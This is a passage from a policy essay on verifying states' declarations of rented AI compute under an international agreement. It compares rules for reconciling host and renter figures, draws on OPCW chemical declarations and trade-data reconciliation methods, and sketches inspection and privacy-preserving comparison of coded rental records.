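Two states can disagree even if they use the same threshold. In one OPCW example, both apply it to each trading company instead of to the national total. State A declares 1.2 tonnes and State B declares 2.6, because each leaves out different small traders. Chemical declarations can also contain an entry such as "less than 30 tonnes", which shows that there was trade without giving the exact amount. A similar entry would work well for small rentals, because a partner's larger figure would no longer suggest that the other state had concealed a rental.

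States need to be able to correct mistakes without a penalty, or they will defend bad figures. But if corrections are never penalized, B can leave out rentals and add them only when A's declaration reveals them. The secretariat should therefore keep the original figures and look for patterns in the corrections. If honest mistakes were equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of eight corrections in a row all raising B's figure would be 1 in 256.

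**Inspection.** States may hesitate to accuse each other, so a large remaining gap should trigger an inspection automatically. Routine inspections are also easier to accept. In 2024, OPCW inspectors visited 200 industrial sites, and after 108 of those visits they recommended that states provide more information in their declarations. For compute, inspectors would start with the provider's billing records and the customer's payments and job logs. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusing to cooperate as a procedural violation, even when nobody has proved a more serious one.

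### Which figure should count meanwhile?

Suppose A declares that it rented 100 million chip-hours to B, and B declares 80 million. The table shows their accounts under different rules, in millions of chip-hours.

| Rule | A subtracts | B adds | Error in the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state's own figure | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Host's figure for both | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Renter's figure for both | 80 | 80 | 0 |
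| Higher figure for both | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Average for both | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Lower figure for the host, higher for the renting state | 80 | 100 | +20 |

Any rule that uses one figure for both accounts makes the total correct. The rules differ in how they reward a false declaration.

Using the host's figure is reasonable for accuracy, because the host has the meters and the bills. But B's declaration would then have no effect on its account, so B would have little reason to prepare a good one. A host near its ceiling could also invent rental hours and attribute them to B.

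The renter's figure has the opposite problem. If B declared nothing, the whole rental would disappear from its account until somebody resolved the dispute. A trade database that the National Bureau of Economic Research built from UN data uses the importer's figure whenever it is available. This makes more sense for goods than for compute, because customs officers inspect imports to collect tariffs.

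Using the higher figure removes B's gain from leaving out a rental, but A can still benefit by exaggerating, and every honest overstatement is included in the total. Shaar calculates in *Reconciling International Trade Data* that world trade in 2016 was worth $14.7 trillion using the higher figure for each pair of countries, and $11.8 trillion using the lower.

Averaging the two declarations encourages both states to exaggerate in opposite directions. If B declares none of the 100 million chip-hours, the average is 50 million, so half of what B hid remains uncounted.

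The last rule counts the disputed hours against both states' ceilings, so A gains nothing by declaring too much and B gains nothing by declaring too little. A state near its ceiling therefore has a reason to settle the dispute. The rule is harsh on an honest state whose partner made a mistake, and a hostile state could abuse it. If B declared nothing, A could not subtract any of the rental, while B's total would be no higher than if it had told the truth.

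Combining two rules would probably work best. Through day 65, both states would use the lower figure, which keeps the disputed hours in the host's account and the world total correct. From day 66, the renting state would have to use the higher figure while the host kept the lower one. The panel's decision would then apply to the whole quarter, so nobody could gain from delay.

In the example, both accounts would first use 80 million chip-hours. From day 66, A would subtract 80 million and B would add 100 million. If inspectors found that B had omitted a 20 million chip-hour rental, both would use 100 million, and if they found that A had invented the rental, both would use 80 million. The panel should also be able to reduce the allowance of a state that had lied, since the other state might have turned away customers while waiting.

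### Can past accuracy decide?

Trade economists have tried to judge which country's figure is more reliable by checking how well each country's records agree with those of all its partners. Shaar reviews several methods. Gehlhar's method for GTAP, a trade database used in economic models, counts a flow as matched if the two figures differ by no more than a fifth of the importer's figure. A country's score is the share of its trade that matches, and Gehlhar uses the figure from the country with the higher score.

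Because Gehlhar divides by the importer's figure, records of 40 and 33 fail the test if the exporter's is higher and pass if the importer's is. Shaar proposes a Trade Data Quality Index that avoids this problem. For each pair of countries, similarity is

S = 1 − |X − M| ÷ (X + M)

where X is the exporter's figure and M is the importer's. Each country's average gives more weight to its larger partners. The index then multiplies this average by the percentage of its partners' reported flows that the country also reported, so a country can't get a high score by leaving out difficult entries.

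The next table applies the index to an invented set of declarations, in millions of chip-hours.

| Host and renting state | Host declares | Renting state declares | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 80 | 0.889 |
| A and D | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| A and E | 40 | 36 | 0.947 |
| F and B | 25 | 20 | 0.889 |
| G and B | 5 | Nothing | Not included |

A's average similarity is 0.934, and it declared all three rentals that its partners declared, so it scores 93.4. B's average is 0.889, but it declared only two of the three rentals that hosts declared, so it scores 59.3. Shaar's method would therefore use A's 100 million for the rental between A and B. Gehlhar's method would also use A's figure, because half of A's declared hours match by its test and none of B's do.

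BACI, a trade database from the French research center CEPII, uses a weighted average instead of choosing one country's figure. It estimates reliability in a different way, but applying the scores above as weights gives

(93.4 × 100 + 59.3 × 80) ÷ (93.4 + 59.3) = 92.2 million

Shaar objects that a weighted average can be less accurate than the better of the two records, which is true if one record is nearly right and the other is far off. But if both contain independent errors of similar size, a simple average has a typical error about 30 percent smaller than that of either record. Whether to average the records or use only one therefore depends on why the figures differ, which the states are trying to find out.

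Scores would be a bad way to settle disputes under a treaty because they measure agreement, not truth. If A and B dealt only with each other, both would score 88.9, and the tie would leave the dispute unresolved. B could also raise its score by reporting small rentals correctly. If it declared the correct 25 million from F and 5 million from G but still hid 20 million from A, its score would rise to 91.9. If E then declared 30 million instead of 36 million, A's score would fall to 91.6, and B's false figure would be used because of a mistake by a state not involved in the rental.

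A state can also disagree with its partners and still be right. Shaar always uses Hong Kong's own figures for Hong Kong's exports, whatever the scores, because some partners with good records wrongly treat Chinese goods as coming from Hong Kong. A state with many intermediaries could get a low score for the same reason. Scores would still help inspectors decide which disputes to look at first.

### Why balanced figures can hide evasion

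Economists who study world trade need one figure for each flow, and they can accept errors in individual flows if the overall picture is better. Shaar finds that for countries with poor data, measured trade relative to the size of their economies is about 14 percent higher with reconciled figures than with the countries' own.

Anyone monitoring an agreement also needs to know how the figures differed before they were reconciled. If a database replaces both 100 million and 80 million with 92.2 million, the gap disappears, and an analyst can no longer see whether B's omissions grew as it approached its ceiling. Even if B left out the same share every quarter, its omissions would appear only as slightly lower official figures.

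The method may also assume there is no evasion. According to Shaar, BACI's model assumes that countries' errors are centered on zero. Smugglers and importers who understate values make recorded trade too low, so their errors don't cancel out. A renting state that wants to stay under its ceiling would also tend to err in one direction.

The secretariat should therefore keep both original declarations, every correction and the provisional figure in separate fields. It could publish a balanced estimate of world compute for researchers, as long as nobody used it to decide whether a state had cheated.

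### Comparing records without revealing them

Companies don't want competitors to learn how many chips they rent, and governments may not want others to know what their armed forces use. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information. The secretariat could reduce this risk by hiding details, but every method of doing so also makes some errors harder to find.

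Declaring only national totals is the simplest method. The partner government learns how much compute its companies rented from the host, but not which companies rented it or when. Totals can still reveal business secrets. If a host has only two providers, either can subtract its own figure from the published total to get its competitor's. Chemical declarations also use yearly totals for each pair of countries, which may be one reason discrepancies between them are hard to resolve. If country A declares 55 tonnes and country B declares 20, neither figure shows which shipment caused the difference.

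Coded contracts preserve more detail. The OPCW gives each discrepancy a key code and tells states not to name the other country when they email about it. States can send confidential explanations through the OPCW's secure electronic system or deliver them by hand. By the middle of 2025, 67 states had active users on that system, but only 43 had used it for that year's declarations (OPCW, 2025). Many others still sent theirs in other ways.

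For compute, the rental code on the suggested declaration form could replace the names of the provider and customer. The codes should be random, because consecutive numbers would reveal how many contracts a provider had signed. Codes hide identities less well for very large rentals. If a declaration lists 45,800 chips at one site, anyone who follows the industry could probably guess the customer.

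The states could also use private set intersection to compare their codes without showing each other their lists. Each state converts a rental code into a number and raises it to a secret power. The states exchange the results, and each raises the other's result to its own secret power. The final numbers match if both states started with the same code.

Suppose the code becomes 2, A's secret power is 3, and B's is 5. A calculates 2³ = 8 and sends it to B, which calculates 8⁵ = 32,768. B calculates 2⁵ = 32 and sends it to A, which calculates 32³ = 32,768. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after a division, so that nobody can work backwards to the code. Technology companies already use related methods to compare customer lists.

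This method would reveal which rentals appear on both lists and how many entries each list has. Its main weakness is that it hides the unmatched entries, which are the ones the secretariat most needs to see. A mistyped code would also look like a missing rental. The states would therefore have to agree in advance that the secretariat could open unmatched entries. For matched entries, similar methods could compare the hours and reveal only whether the gap exceeded the tolerance.

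None of these methods can prevent a state from leaving a rental off its list. A state could also add guessed codes to its list to find out what its partner has declared, though a correct guess would be almost impossible if the real codes were long and random. Both governments would need to inspect the software, since each would suspect the other of hiding a way to read its list.

Military rentals need more protection, although governments will probably run their most secret work on chips they control. A state could give the secretariat its total and a separate hash for each rental, without sharing the details. In a dispute, the state would reveal only the disputed entry, and the hash would show that the entry hadn't changed since filing. If the state refused to reveal it, the provisional rule would continue to apply. In the example, B could keep the disputed rental secret by accepting another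 20 million chip-hours in its account.
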